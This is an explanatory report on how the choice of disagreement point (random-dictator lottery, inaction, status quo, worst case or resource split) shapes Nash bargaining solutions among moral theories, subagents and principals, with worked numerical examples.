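# Random-Dictator, Inaction and Status-Quo Baselines in Bargaining Among Moral Theories, Subagents and Principals

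## Why a bargaining model needs a baseline

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies what deal parties will reach, or ought to reach, when all of them can gain from a deal but they rank the possible deals differently. Every bargaining model contains a baseline, which is the outcome it assumes if the parties do not agree. Since 2009, philosophers have used bargaining models to work out what an agent should do when several moral theories, none of which the agent fully believes, recommend different actions. The same mathematics applies to one person's competing goals and to several people who share control of a decision.

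The baseline is hard to define in some of these newer uses. An employer and a union know roughly what follows if their talks fail, but it is unclear what it would mean for talks between two moral theories to fail. The main proposals are a lottery over each party's favourite option, doing nothing, and keeping the current state. Switching between them can change the final decision as much as a large change in how strongly the agent believes each theory.

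### Theories, subagents and principals as parties

People can be unsure about morality itself, just as they can be unsure whether it will rain. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and they call the probability that an agent gives to a moral theory a credence. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) uses the case of Kira, who has to order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry, and would enjoy the pie most. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% to one on which the welfare of pigs also counts but that of clams hardly does, 10% to one on which all animals count, and 20% to a rule that forbids eating pork.

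Kira could follow the view she believes most and eat the pie, though she is 60% sure that this is wrong. Or she could score each dish on each view, multiply the scores by her credences and add them up. This method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, has had the most sustained support in recent work, but it needs a common scale. Kira would have to compare the wrong of breaking an absolute ban on pork with the loss of a nicer dinner on a utilitarian view, and no way of doing that is widely accepted. The method also allows a theory in which she has almost no credence to determine her choice, if the stakes are high enough according to that theory.

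Nick Bostrom, working with Toby Ord, proposed a different model in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*. Each moral theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the agent does what the parliament decides. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism might then live mostly selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risk, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away everything else for that. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and said it was under-determined.

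In Bostrom's model, the delegates' beliefs about voting already imply a baseline. They believe that an action's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes, although the action with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord keep this feature in their fuller version. If the delegates strike no deals, each votes for the option that their theory ranks first, and they expect a lottery over these favourites, weighted by credence. If they knew that the majority would win, a theory with 51% of the delegates would get its favourite with or without a deal, so its delegates would have no reason to concede anything.

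Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and keep the bargaining, which lets them use standard bargaining theory from economics. They are lukewarm about the result and tentatively prefer at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In a later version of the paper, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) describe the process as bargaining among internal parts of the agent, each committed to a different theory. This makes moral theories similar to subagents, which are parts of one agent modelled as having their own preferences. In the blog post *Respecting your local preferences*, for example, two thirds of a person wants to save the world, one third wants to play a video game, and the two parts bargain over the person's time. Principals, the people or groups on whose behalf someone makes a decision, are the most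 familiar case, since they can literally negotiate. In this report, "party" means a moral theory, a subagent or a principal.

### The Nash solution

The formal model goes back to Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which starts from preferences over lotteries. In Nash's example, a Mr Smith may expect a Buick, a Cadillac, or a coin toss between them. If his preferences among such prospects are consistent in certain ways, they can be represented by numbers, called utilities, where the utility of a coin toss is the average of the utilities of its two results. Utilities measure strength of preference. If a party prefers A to C and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, then B's utility is 70% of the way up from C's to A's. But utilities have no natural zero or unit, just as temperatures have none on the Celsius and Fahrenheit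 scales. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every moral theory ranks risky options in this way, but concede that some do not, such as a theory that judges a gamble only by its worst result.

If uᵢ(a) is the utility of option a to party i, each option is a point with one coordinate per party. The feasible set contains these points and the points for lotteries between options. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who cannot agree on the park or the cinema but can always agree to toss a coin. Lotteries make the set convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and the Pareto frontier is the set of feasible points from which no Pareto improvement is possible.

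The disagreement point, d, is the list of utilities that the baseline gives, one per party. So the baseline is an event or a policy, and d records what each party thinks of it. The weighted Nash solution is the feasible option a, no worse than d for anyone, that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

where pᵢ is the credence or weight of party i and the weights sum to 1. In words: take each party's gain over the baseline, raise it to the power of that party's weight, and multiply.

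Nash proved that maximizing the equal-weight product is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule leaves no Pareto improvement unused, treats the parties alike when their situations are alike, does not depend on the units of utility, and makes the same choice when options it did not choose are removed. Kıbrıs explains that dropping the equal-treatment condition gives the weighted versions. All four conditions take d as given, so they don't help in choosing it.

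The exponents also keep the outcome the same when a moral theory is split into identical copies. If an agent divides 90% credence in utilitarianism between two copies, with 50% in one and 40% in the other, nothing changes, because g^0.5 × g^0.4 = g^0.9. A rule that follows the single most probable theory fails this test, since dividing utilitarianism into enough varieties could make a rival theory with 10% credence the most probable.

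The product also removes the need for a common scale. Suppose that party 1's utilities all change from u to 2u + 5, which describes the same preferences. The 5 cancels because it occurs in both u₁(a) and d₁. Party 1's gain doubles for every option, so every option's product grows by the same factor, 2^p₁, and the same option still has the largest product. In a weighted sum, doubling one party's utilities would double that party's influence. In an example from Kıbrıs's survey, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, with straight-line utilities and equal weights. The Nash solution is a tariff of one half, and doubling all the Union's utilities does not change it. But because the solution depends on gains over d, the model needs a disagreement point in place of a common zero.

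### How the disagreement point affects the result

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt identify two effects of the baseline, d. First, it rules out any agreement that leaves some party worse off than the baseline would, because, in Kıbrıs's terms, each bargainer can bring about disagreement alone by refusing. Weights play no part at this stage, so a theory with 1% credence has the same veto as a theory with 99%.

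Second, d strengthens any party that would lose little from failure. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the terms pᵢ log(uᵢ(a) − dᵢ). A small extra utility ε for party i adds about pᵢε / (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ) to that sum, so a further unit for a party counts more when its gain over the baseline is smaller.

Suppose that, for the person who wants to save the world and to play a video game, each part's utility is its share of the time. If both parts get nothing without a deal, d = (0, 0), and the product is largest when world-saving gets two thirds of the time and gaming one third. If the person would instead play for half the day and waste the rest, d = (0, ½), and the same weights give one third to world-saving and two thirds to gaming. The first calculation also has a baseline, but it is easy to miss because with d = (0, 0) the formula is just a weighted product of utilities.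 The blog post *Unpacking geometric rationality*, which discusses a theory of choice built on such products, notes that multiplying raw utilities amounts to assuming a fallback of zero for each party.

When two parties divide a fixed total of 1 in this way, the solution has a simple form:

uᵢ = dᵢ + pᵢ(1 − d₁ − d₂)

Each party keeps its fallback, and the parties divide what remains by weight. Raising a party's own fallback by 0.1 therefore raises its final share by 0.1 × (1 − pᵢ), which is 0.01 for a party with a weight of 0.9 and 0.09 for a party with a weight of 0.1. So the baseline matters most to the parties in which the agent has the least credence.

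A baseline that is bad enough for one theory can outweigh credence entirely. Suppose two theories, with credences of 0.99 and 0.01, disagree about two options, and each assigns utility 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other. Suppose also that the baseline has utility 0 for the improbable theory and −99 for the probable one. The formula then gives the probable theory a utility of 0.99 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0, so the option favoured by the 1% theory wins outright. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this result, but they say it is unclear whether real cases meet it, because nobody has settled how to identify the baseline, d.

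The effect has the same direction in more general bargaining problems. According to *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987), the best-known solutions all give a party a higher payoff when its own disagreement utility rises and nothing else changes. With three or more parties, a better fallback for one can also help another.

### Where a baseline could come from

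Nash treated the point of "no cooperation between the bargainers" as given by the situation, and in his examples it is. Bill and Jack have goods to barter and no money. If they do not trade, each keeps what he has. In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Both gains can be measured because the outcome without a trade is known. Similarly, without an agreement in the accession case, the candidate country keeps its present tariff and stays outside the Union.

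Even among real principals, where there is often a fact about what would happen without agreement, some care is needed over which fact to use. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish endless deadlock from an outside option, which is something a party can get by leaving the table. In the model they describe, two equally patient people take turns proposing divisions of a dollar, and with rapid offers each gets about 50 cents. Giving one of them an outside option of 30 cents changes nothing, since leaving would be worse than the deal already on offer, whereas using that 30 cents as the disagreement utility in the Nash formula would give that person 65. If the outside option is worth 60 cents, that person gets about 60. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, show that alternating offers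 do approach the Nash solution, whether the parties settle out of impatience or for fear that talks will break down, but only if the disagreement point is the right one for the case.

Moral theories are in a worse position. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that theories bargain only metaphorically, and that there is no evident fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. They treat the disagreement point as something to choose so that the model as a whole gives acceptable advice. This is reasonable, but it weakens one attraction of the bargaining approach, because a modeller who can choose the disagreement point has a good deal of control over the answer.

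One candidate is the random-dictator baseline, a lottery that picks each party's favourite option with probability equal to that party's credence or weight. This is what Bostrom's delegates would expect if they made no deals. The related resource-split baseline gives each party a proportional share of the resources to spend alone. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the fact that philanthropists already divide billions of dollars in roughly this way. The inaction baseline is whatever follows if the agent does nothing, and the status-quo baseline is the continuation of the current state, policy or course of events. These two often coincide, as when a donor with a standing order does nothing and keeps giving. They differ for a donor who has to sign a cheque every year, because continuing the current policy then requires action.

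Another possible baseline, the worst-case point, is purely mathematical. It gives every party its lowest available utility, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it the anti-utopia point. There may be no single option that produces it, since the worst option for one party may be excellent for another. We can define this point without saying what happens if bargaining fails, but we must decide which options count as available, as one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's cases shows. Abdullah runs a grant programme and divides his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans. He has four applications, listed here with their utilities on the first and second view: cash transfers to the poor (10, 10), leaflets promoting veganism (20, 0), eradicating a disease that harms people and some animals (15, 9), and a cruel and useless programme of experiments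 on rats (−50, 0).

Nobody would fund the rat experiments, which are worse than the cash transfers on both views. If the worst-case point is computed from the Pareto frontier alone, it is (10, 0). With equal credences, the disease project then wins with gains of 5 and 9, because the cash transfers and the leaflets each give one party no gain. If the worst-case point is computed from all four applications, it drops to (−50, 0). The cash transfers then win with gains of 60 and 10, a product of 600, against 65 and 9 for the disease project, a product of 585. Adding a proposal that neither party would fund therefore switches the grant from the disease project to the cash transfers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this kind of sensitivity as a reason to compute the worst-case point from the frontier only.

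### One decision, three baselines

An agent has credence 0.9 in one moral theory and 0.1 in another. Party 1 represents the more probable theory and party 2 represents the other. An option gives party 1 utility x and party 2 utility y, and the feasible set is the quarter disc x² + y² ≤ 1 with x and y at least 0. Each party's utility runs from 0 for its worst available result to 1 for its best, so it measures where an option falls in that party's own range and doesn't imply a comparison between the parties. The model covers only this decision, though bundling it with others can change which option the Nash solution selects.

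The solution must lie on the arc x² + y² = 1, because from any point inside it both parties could gain. On the arc, a small increase in y costs y/x times as much in x. At the best point the two effects on the logarithm of the product cancel:

0.1 / (y − d₂) = (y/x) × 0.9 / (x − d₁), or 9y(y − d₂) = x(x − d₁)

With inaction as the baseline, the disagreement point is (0, 0), which here is also the worst-case point. The condition becomes 9y² = x², so x = 3y. Then 10y² = 1, so y = 0.316 and x = 0.949.

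The random-dictator lottery picks party 1's favourite, (1, 0), with probability 0.9 and party 2's favourite, (0, 1), with probability 0.1, so d = (0.9, 0.1). Substituting x² = 1 − y² into the condition gives 10y² − 0.9y + 0.9x = 1. Solving numerically on the arc gives y = 0.160 and x = 0.987.

For the status-quo baseline, suppose earlier choices have led to (0.2, 0.8), which favors party 2. The same substitution gives 10y² − 7.2y + 0.2x = 1, so y = 0.827 and x = 0.562.

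| Baseline | Disagreement point | Nash solution | Gains over the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictator | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.987, 0.160) | (0.087, 0.060) |
| Inaction | (0, 0) | (0.949, 0.316) | (0.949, 0.316) |
| Status quo | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.562, 0.827) | (0.362, 0.027) |

The agent's credences are the same in every row, yet party 1, the theory with 90% credence, gets close to its maximum utility under the lottery and little more than half of it under the status quo. Most of that drop comes from the veto. Party 2 will accept nothing below 0.8, which caps party 1 at 0.6, and party 1's credence of 0.9 only brings it close to that cap. With the disagreement point at (0, 0), party 1's utility on this arc is the square root of its credence, so it would get 0.562 only if its credence were about 0.32. Moving the baseline from inaction to this status quo therefore lowers party 1's utility as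 much as losing almost two thirds of its credence would. A status quo at (0.8, 0.2) would have led to (0.964, 0.266) instead.

The quarter circle comes from a 2014 thread on the forum LessWrong, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. One participant proposed the lottery over favourites as the natural disagreement point, calling it "the outcome with no trade". Another suggested that, because credence already determines the lottery, the parties should bargain from there with equal exponents, which gives about (0.957, 0.289). The commenter thought this gave more to the less probable theory than weighted bargaining from (0, 0), but had miscalculated the latter as (0.98, 0.16). The correct value is (0.949, 0.316), so the proposal actually gives that theory less. A participant who had also favoured equal exponents later withdrew the argument, because nine delegates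 who each bargain for the same theory contribute nine identical factors to the product, which is the same as an exponent of nine. On that reading, credence should determine both the lottery and the exponents, and the theory with 10% credence gets 0.160, little more than the 0.1 it would get from the lottery.

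## A lottery over each party's favourite option

With the random-dictator baseline, each party's fallback is what it expects from the lottery over favourites. If aⱼ* is party j's favourite option and pⱼ is party j's credence or weight, party i's disagreement utility is

dᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ uᵢ(aⱼ*)

In words, party i values every party's favourite option, including its own, and averages these values, weighted by credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt define the point this way and list it among several reasonably natural choices, without settling on one. The name "random dictator" comes from a voting procedure in which a lottery picks one voter, who then decides alone.

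### What the lottery guarantees

The lottery gives party i its best available utility with probability pᵢ. If its utilities run from 0 to 1, its disagreement utility dᵢ is therefore at least pᵢ. Since no party accepts a deal below its disagreement utility, a theory with 10% credence gets an expected utility of at least 0.1, however badly the other theories rate its favourite option. It gets more if it assigns some value to their favourites. This guarantee applies only to expected utility before the draw, and the theory may still end up with a utility of 0 afterwards.

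A modeller can also compute the lottery from credences and utilities alone, whereas using inaction or the status quo requires finding out, or stipulating, what would happen. The parties' utilities don't have to share a common scale, because rescaling a party's utilities rescales its dᵢ in the same way. Dividing a theory into identical copies doesn't change the lottery, since the copies share a favourite and their chances add up to the original chance.

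Options that no party would choose don't affect the random-dictator baseline. In Abdullah's grant programme, the theory that counts all sentient animals favours the vegan leaflets, at (20, 0), and the humans-only theory favours the cash transfers, at (10, 10). With equal credences, d = (15, 5), whether or not anyone applies for money to experiment on rats. The Nash solution from this point is also a lottery, with a 7/9 chance of the disease project and a 2/9 chance of the leaflets, worth about (16.1, 7). It isn't the disease project alone, because that gives the first theory 15, the same as its expected value without a deal. Options that no party would choose can affect the worst-case point unless the modeller computes it from the Pareto frontier.

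In the 2014 thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a participant suggested starting instead from each theory's worst utility, or from the life of a typical person. The reply was that the parliamentary model already describes what happens without any trade, so it was hard to see how any other starting point could be justified. This is a good argument within Bostrom's model, where an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. It is much weaker for Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, which has no voting. Nothing in that model makes the lottery the outcome without trade, so the lottery has to be justified by its properties.

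### When there is nothing to trade

One of those properties is a close relation to bargaining from the worst-case point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt state in their Proposition 1 that when two theories disagree about two options, the Nash solution from the worst-case point is exactly the random-dictator lottery.

The proof is short. Let theory 1, with credence p, prefer a₁, and let theory 2, with credence 1 − p, prefer a₂. Measure each theory's utility from 0 for the option it likes less to 1 for the other, so that the worst-case point is (0, 0). The agent can choose either option or a lottery between them. A lottery that picks a₁ with probability λ gives theory 1 a utility of λ and theory 2 a utility of 1 − λ. The Nash solution maximises

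λ^p × (1 − λ)^(1 − p)

or, equivalently, its logarithm, p log λ + (1 − p) log(1 − λ). The slope of the logarithm is p/λ − (1 − p)/(1 − λ), which is positive when λ is below p, zero when λ = p and negative when λ is above p. So the best lottery picks a₁ with probability p, which is what the random dictator does.

The result holds for any number of theories if there are only two options. When each theory's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, all the theories that prefer a₁ have the same utilities, so they can be treated as one theory whose exponent is the sum of theirs.

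Bargaining from the lottery gives the same answer in this case. The lottery lies on the straight line between the two options, where one party can gain only if the other loses, so there is no deal to make. The choice between the lottery and the worst-case point therefore matters only when some third option makes both parties better off than the lottery does.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with such an option. Two theories value three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1). From the worst-case point, the Nash solution is the middle option, the compromise, whenever theory 1's credence is between 0.3 and 0.7. Repeating the calculation from the random-dictator point, with credences as exponents, narrows that range to between about 0.44 and 0.56. If theory 1 has a credence of 0.6, it already expects 0.6 from the random-dictator lottery, so the compromise offers it a gain of only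 0.1, compared with 0.3 for theory 2. Both theories still prefer the compromise to that lottery, but the solution is now an 88% chance of the compromise and a 12% chance of theory 1's favourite, which theory 1 prefers to the compromise alone.

### Random dictatorship as a floor

Economists used random dictatorship as a standard for bargaining rules long before anyone applied those rules to moral theories. Their condition, called midpoint domination, requires an agreement between two equally weighted parties to give each at least the average of its disagreement utility and the highest utility it could get without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement. Each party would expect this average if a fair coin decided who dictated the terms.

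Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, credits midpoint domination to Sobel, who proved in 1981 that the Nash solution meets it. Two years later, Moulin proved that the Nash solution is the only rule that meets midpoint domination and also makes the same choice when unchosen options are removed. His result replaces three of Nash's four conditions with a single one about random dictators.

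De Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, derives the same rule differently, by combining midpoint domination with the condition that the agreement must stay the same if the disagreement point moves part of the way towards it. On the quarter circle from the previous section, with credences of 0.9 and 0.1, bargaining from (0, 0) leads to (0.949, 0.316), and so does bargaining from the halfway point, (0.474, 0.158). The random-dictator point (0.9, 0.1) is below the line from (0, 0) to the agreement, since party 2 would need 0.3 to be on it. Bargaining from that point therefore favours party 1.

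De Clippel thinks random dictatorship needs amending only because it is inefficient, and he describes most bargaining rules as ways of dividing the surplus it leaves. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the best-known rival of Nash's, also satisfies midpoint domination. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, derive another rule from five standard conditions. It gives each of n players 1/n of the best that player could get, then divides the remainder equally. These rules divide the surplus differently, but each guarantees every player at least the expected payoff from the lottery.

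The Nash solution also respects a floor of this kind when weights are unequal. Let s be the weighted Nash solution from the worst-case point d, and let gᵢ = sᵢ − dᵢ be party i's gain. Since s maximises the sum of the terms pᵢ log gᵢ, a small step from s towards any other feasible option v cannot increase that sum. This means that

Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − sᵢ)/gᵢ ≤ 0

and, because the weights sum to 1, that Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − dᵢ)/gᵢ ≤ 1. No term in this second sum is negative, as no option is worse for a party than its worst. So each term on its own is at most 1. Taking v to be party i's favourite gives

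gᵢ ≥ pᵢ × (uᵢ(aᵢ*) − dᵢ)

so a party with 10% of the weight gets at least 10% of the distance from its worst utility to its best.

This strengthens the case for using the lottery as a standard but weakens the case for using it as a baseline. A modeller who wants every theory to get a share of its range in proportion to credence can achieve that without the lottery, by bargaining from the worst-case point. Using the lottery as the baseline also guarantees each party the lottery's full value, including whatever it gains from the other parties' favourites. This matters in an example that De Clippel uses to mark the limits of his theorem. The options are all the mixtures of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), with (0, 0) as the disagreement point and equal weights. The Nash solution is (1, 1). Party 1's favourite is (2, 0) and party 2's is (1, 1), so a coin toss between dictators would give party 1 an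 average of 1.5. Party 1 could reasonably complain about a negotiation that leaves it worse off than a coin toss, which cannot happen if the lottery is the disagreement point.

Midpoint domination also presupposes a baseline, since each dictator must leave the others at least as well off as at d. On the quarter circle with the status quo at (0.2, 0.8), the best outcome a dictator could choose for party 1 is (0.6, 0.8), and the best for party 2 is (0.2, 0.980). Drawing between them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 gives (0.56, 0.818). The Nash solution from that status quo, (0.562, 0.827), is slightly better for both parties, as the theory requires, but it still gives party 1 far less than the 0.9 it would get from an unrestricted draw. The theorems therefore support a lottery within limits set by a prior baseline, and a defender of the random-dictator baseline needs a separate argument for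 removing those limits.

### Credence in the baseline and in the exponents

If credence determines the lottery, it is debatable whether it should also determine the exponents. In the quarter-circle case, Party 1 starts with 0.9 because of its credence, so also giving it nine tenths of the weight in dividing the surplus seems to count that credence twice. The table shows what the less probable theory gets on the quarter circle under each procedure, at two levels of credence.

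| Procedure | Utility of a theory with credence 0.1 | Utility of a theory with credence 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery, no bargaining | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Bargaining from the lottery, credences as exponents | 0.160 | 0.016 |
| Bargaining from the lottery, equal exponents | 0.289 | 0.085 |
| Bargaining from (0, 0), credences as exponents | 0.316 | 0.100 |

On this frontier, bargaining from the worst-case point is the most generous procedure for the improbable theory at both levels of credence.

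The argument for counting once is that someone with a good fallback already gets a better deal in ordinary bargaining, with no added bonus for having it. Equal exponents treat moral theories the same way.

But equal exponents make the result depend on how one counts theories. Suppose the agent splits the 90% theory into two identical copies with 45% each. The lottery stays at (0.9, 0.1), but the product now contains party 1's gain twice, and the solution moves from (0.957, 0.289) to (0.970, 0.241). More copies would move it further. This is a serious defect because there is no agreed way to decide whether two versions of utilitarianism are one theory or two.

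The charge of double counting also seems to conflate two uses of credence. In the baseline, credence determines what each party can expect without a deal, while in the exponents it determines how the parties divide the gains from a deal. An agent who thinks one theory is nine times as likely as another has no obvious reason to consider this in the lottery but ignore it when dividing the gains. Among principals, the problem often doesn't arise. If ten people have one vote each, each gets a tenth of the chances in the lottery and one factor in the product. A bloc of six then gets six tenths of the chances and six of the ten factors without any improper counting.

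### Voting with a lottery in reserve

Newberry and Ord have their delegates bargain under a rule they call proportional-chances voting, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Before voting, delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. Newberry and Ord note that the rule is mathematically close to random dictatorship, but they avoid that name because the delegate whose vote is drawn at random may have cast it for a negotiated compromise, and so hardly dictates the outcome.

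They support the rule mainly because it gives a large majority a reason to make concessions, since even a small group of delegates can put an option into the draw that others badly want to keep out. In Kira's case, Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the lentil curry. Few would rank it first, but none objects strongly to it, while 60% object strongly to the pork pie.

*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) applies the same idea to real groups. Each voter fills in two ballots, one naming a possible consensus option and one naming a favourite. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the option on a randomly drawn favourite ballot wins. A group with 40% of the voters can therefore give any option at least a 40% chance of winning by naming it on both ballots.

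In one example, ten people choose among the status quo A, a motion B and an amended motion C. Six prefer A, four prefer B, and all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 1, C at 0.9 and the remaining option at 0. If the group keeps the status quo or takes a majority vote when consensus fails, the outcome is A. The six get 1 by blocking C and 0.9 by accepting it, so they block. If the group instead draws a random ballot when consensus fails, blocking leads to A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The six would then expect 0.6 and the four would expect 0.4, so everyone does better by accepting C.

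Heitzig and Simmons prove that this incentive is robust if voters name their true favourites on the second ballot, which they have good reason to do. An arrangement of ballots is stable if no group of voters, of any size, can change its ballots so that at least one member gains and none loses. If some option is better than the lottery for at least one voter and worse for none, every stable arrangement elects an option that nobody ranks below the lottery, or a mixture of such options. This guarantee can fail if stability only requires that no single voter can gain by changing a ballot. When the consensus ballots are scattered, no single voter can create unanimity, so a group can be stuck with the lottery even though all its members would prefer C.

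The method also misses some deals that the Nash solution would find. Suppose C is worth only 0.55 to the six. They now block C because the random ballot is worth 0.6 to them. A lottery with a 2/3 chance of C and a 1/3 chance of A would give the six 0.7 and the four 0.6, which is better for everyone than the random ballot. But Heitzig and Simmons assume that voters cannot make binding contracts, and if the draw selected C, the six would gain by breaking the deal. We can stipulate that parts of a single agent, or moral theories in a model, make binding agreements, so in this respect the random ballot works better as a baseline for them than as a fallback for voters in a meeting.

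Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) later point out in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* that a random ballot used alone, with no consensus stage, gives voters no reason to choose a compromise, even if it is everybody's second choice. All the benefit comes from using the lottery as a fallback for when consensus fails. They also study the Nash Lottery, in which voters rate the options from 0 to 100 and the rule picks the lottery that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the voters' expected ratings. This amounts to the Nash solution with a rating of zero as everyone's baseline. They prove that only the logarithm distributes power in proportion to group size, a result that is related to Proposition 1 but more general.

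They also asked whether people would accept such methods. In an experiment with real money, a sizeable fraction of participants preferred a rule with an element of chance to plurality voting, but participants in the majority strongly preferred majority rule. Those participants stood to lose by the change, so their preference is little evidence of whether the rule is fair. It does suggest that principals with a majority would resist a random-dictator baseline if they had a say in choosing it.

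### Extreme favourites

A lottery over favourites can pick an option that nearly everyone finds appalling. Newberry and Ord raise this objection and answer it with Bostrom's device, in which the delegates expect a lottery but the option with the most votes wins. They admit that real delegates would eventually see through this, so principals cannot use it. In an imaginary parliament, the device preserves the incentive to compromise, but the minority theory loses its guaranteed chance of winning when no compromise is available. If there are only two options and nothing to trade, for example, a theory with 51% credence always beats one with 49%.

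Anyone who uses the lottery only as the disagreement point in a Nash bargain has a simpler answer, since the agent does not run the lottery if the parties can find something better. An extreme favourite still affects the bargain by lowering the other parties' disagreement utilities, and the size of this effect depends heavily on the exponents.

Suppose two theories have credences of 0.99 and 0.01, and two ordinary options are worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the probable theory's value listed first. With only these options, the improbable theory's favourite is chosen with probability 0.01. If a third option is worth (−99, 1.1), it becomes the improbable theory's favourite, and the disagreement point falls from (0.99, 0.01) to (0, 0.011). With credences as exponents, the Nash solution then picks the improbable theory's ordinary option with a probability of about 0.021. With equal exponents, that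 probability is about 0.51, so a theory with 1% credence controls about half the decision merely because the other theory considers its favourite option catastrophic.

In both versions, a large enough catastrophe gives the improbable theory full control. The loss must be about 9,900 times the probable theory's stake in the ordinary choice if credences are the exponents, but only about 198 times that stake if the exponents are equal. The figure was 99 in the previous section's example, where the catastrophe was certain to follow if the parties failed to agree. So the lottery protects the agent well against improbable and extreme theories, because it discounts their favourites by their credence, but most of this protection disappears if credence does not also enter the exponents. This seems a better reason for counting credence twice than anything in the original thread.

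For decisions that groups make in practice, Heitzig and colleagues limit their proposal to frequent choices that are not momentous. Over many small decisions, a party that loses one draw will win others. If the lottery settles a single irreversible choice, the losing party has no later draws to make up for it, and a guarantee of 10% in expectation may be little comfort.

### Tied favourites and unwilling parties

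The formula for dᵢ assumes that every party has exactly one favourite. If a theory has two options tied for first, and other theories care which of them the agent chooses, the lottery is undefined. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the problem in a footnote and set it aside, and Heitzig and Simmons assume that each voter strictly prefers one option to all others.

Ties are common in ethics because many moral rules forbid some options and are indifferent among the rest. For example, Kira's rule against pork, which has 20% of her credence, permits both the linguine and the curry. Her other views give the pie a 40% chance, the linguine 30% and the curry 10%. Splitting the rule's 20% equally brings the linguine to 40% and the curry to 20%. But the result of an equal split depends on how the menu lists its dishes, since adding a second, almost identical curry would lower the linguine's chance.

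A better repair is to draw a second view to break the tie, with probabilities proportional to the remaining credences. Voting theorists call this random serial dictatorship. Kira has 70% credence in views that prefer linguine to curry and 10% in the view that prefers curry, so the linguine ends up with a 47.5% chance and the curry with 12.5%. Listing another curry doesn't change the linguine's chance. However, the baseline jumps when a tie becomes a very slight preference, and a party might exploit that.

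The parties also may not want a lottery at all. If they expect to face many decisions, they could do better by their own standards if they bargained over the whole series instead of settling each decision by lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a related problem about money. If a donor's two theories each value spending linearly, the Nash formula rates splitting the budget 60:40 and holding a lottery for all of it at 60:40 odds as equally good, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people drawn to splitting a budget would be just as happy with the lottery.

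A baseline can still be suitable if the parties want to avoid it, however, because an unattractive fallback gives them a reason to reach an agreement. Heitzig and Simmons expect voters who dislike randomness to try harder for consensus. The parties' dislike of the lottery is a stronger objection if they could avoid it without agreeing on anything. They cannot do this when they face a single indivisible choice, since a draw or some other rule is needed to settle it. But if they are dividing a budget, each party could spend its own share, and it is hard to see why the lottery should count as the outcome without a deal.

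## Giving each party its own share of the resources

A donor who is torn between two charities can do without a lottery by writing two cheques, which is the idea behind the resource-split baseline. Let xⱼ* be the way party j would spend the whole budget. If each party spends its proportional share in the same way, the agent's overall budget is Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ*, and party i's disagreement utility is

dᵢ = uᵢ(Σⱼ pⱼxⱼ*)

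In words, party i values a single budget that blends everyone's favourites, where the lottery formula averages its values for the separate favourites.

### Why the parties might own their shares

In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) imagines an agent who divides money and time among internal parts, each certain of one moral theory. In one example, a donor has 60% credence in a total utilitarian view, on which reducing existential risk does hundreds of times more good than relieving poverty. The donor's other 40% is in a view on which morality is about making existing people happy, so relieving poverty comes first. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would send all the money to reducing existential risk, even if the donor had only 1% credence in the utilitarian view. If each part controls its own share, the donor splits the money 60:40. A religion that promises to save souls from damnation,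 but in which the donor has almost no credence, gets almost nothing.

Lloyd explains in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* why the shares should count as property. Societies never have enough resources to satisfy everyone, and one solution is to let people own things and trade them. A morally uncertain donor has a similar problem, because there isn't enough money to give both charities all they could use. If each theory owns its share, it can turn down any deal that is worse than spending the share alone, so the baseline follows from treating the shares as property. Kaczmarek and colleagues, including Plant and Lloyd, say the same of their version, the Moral Marketplace Theory.

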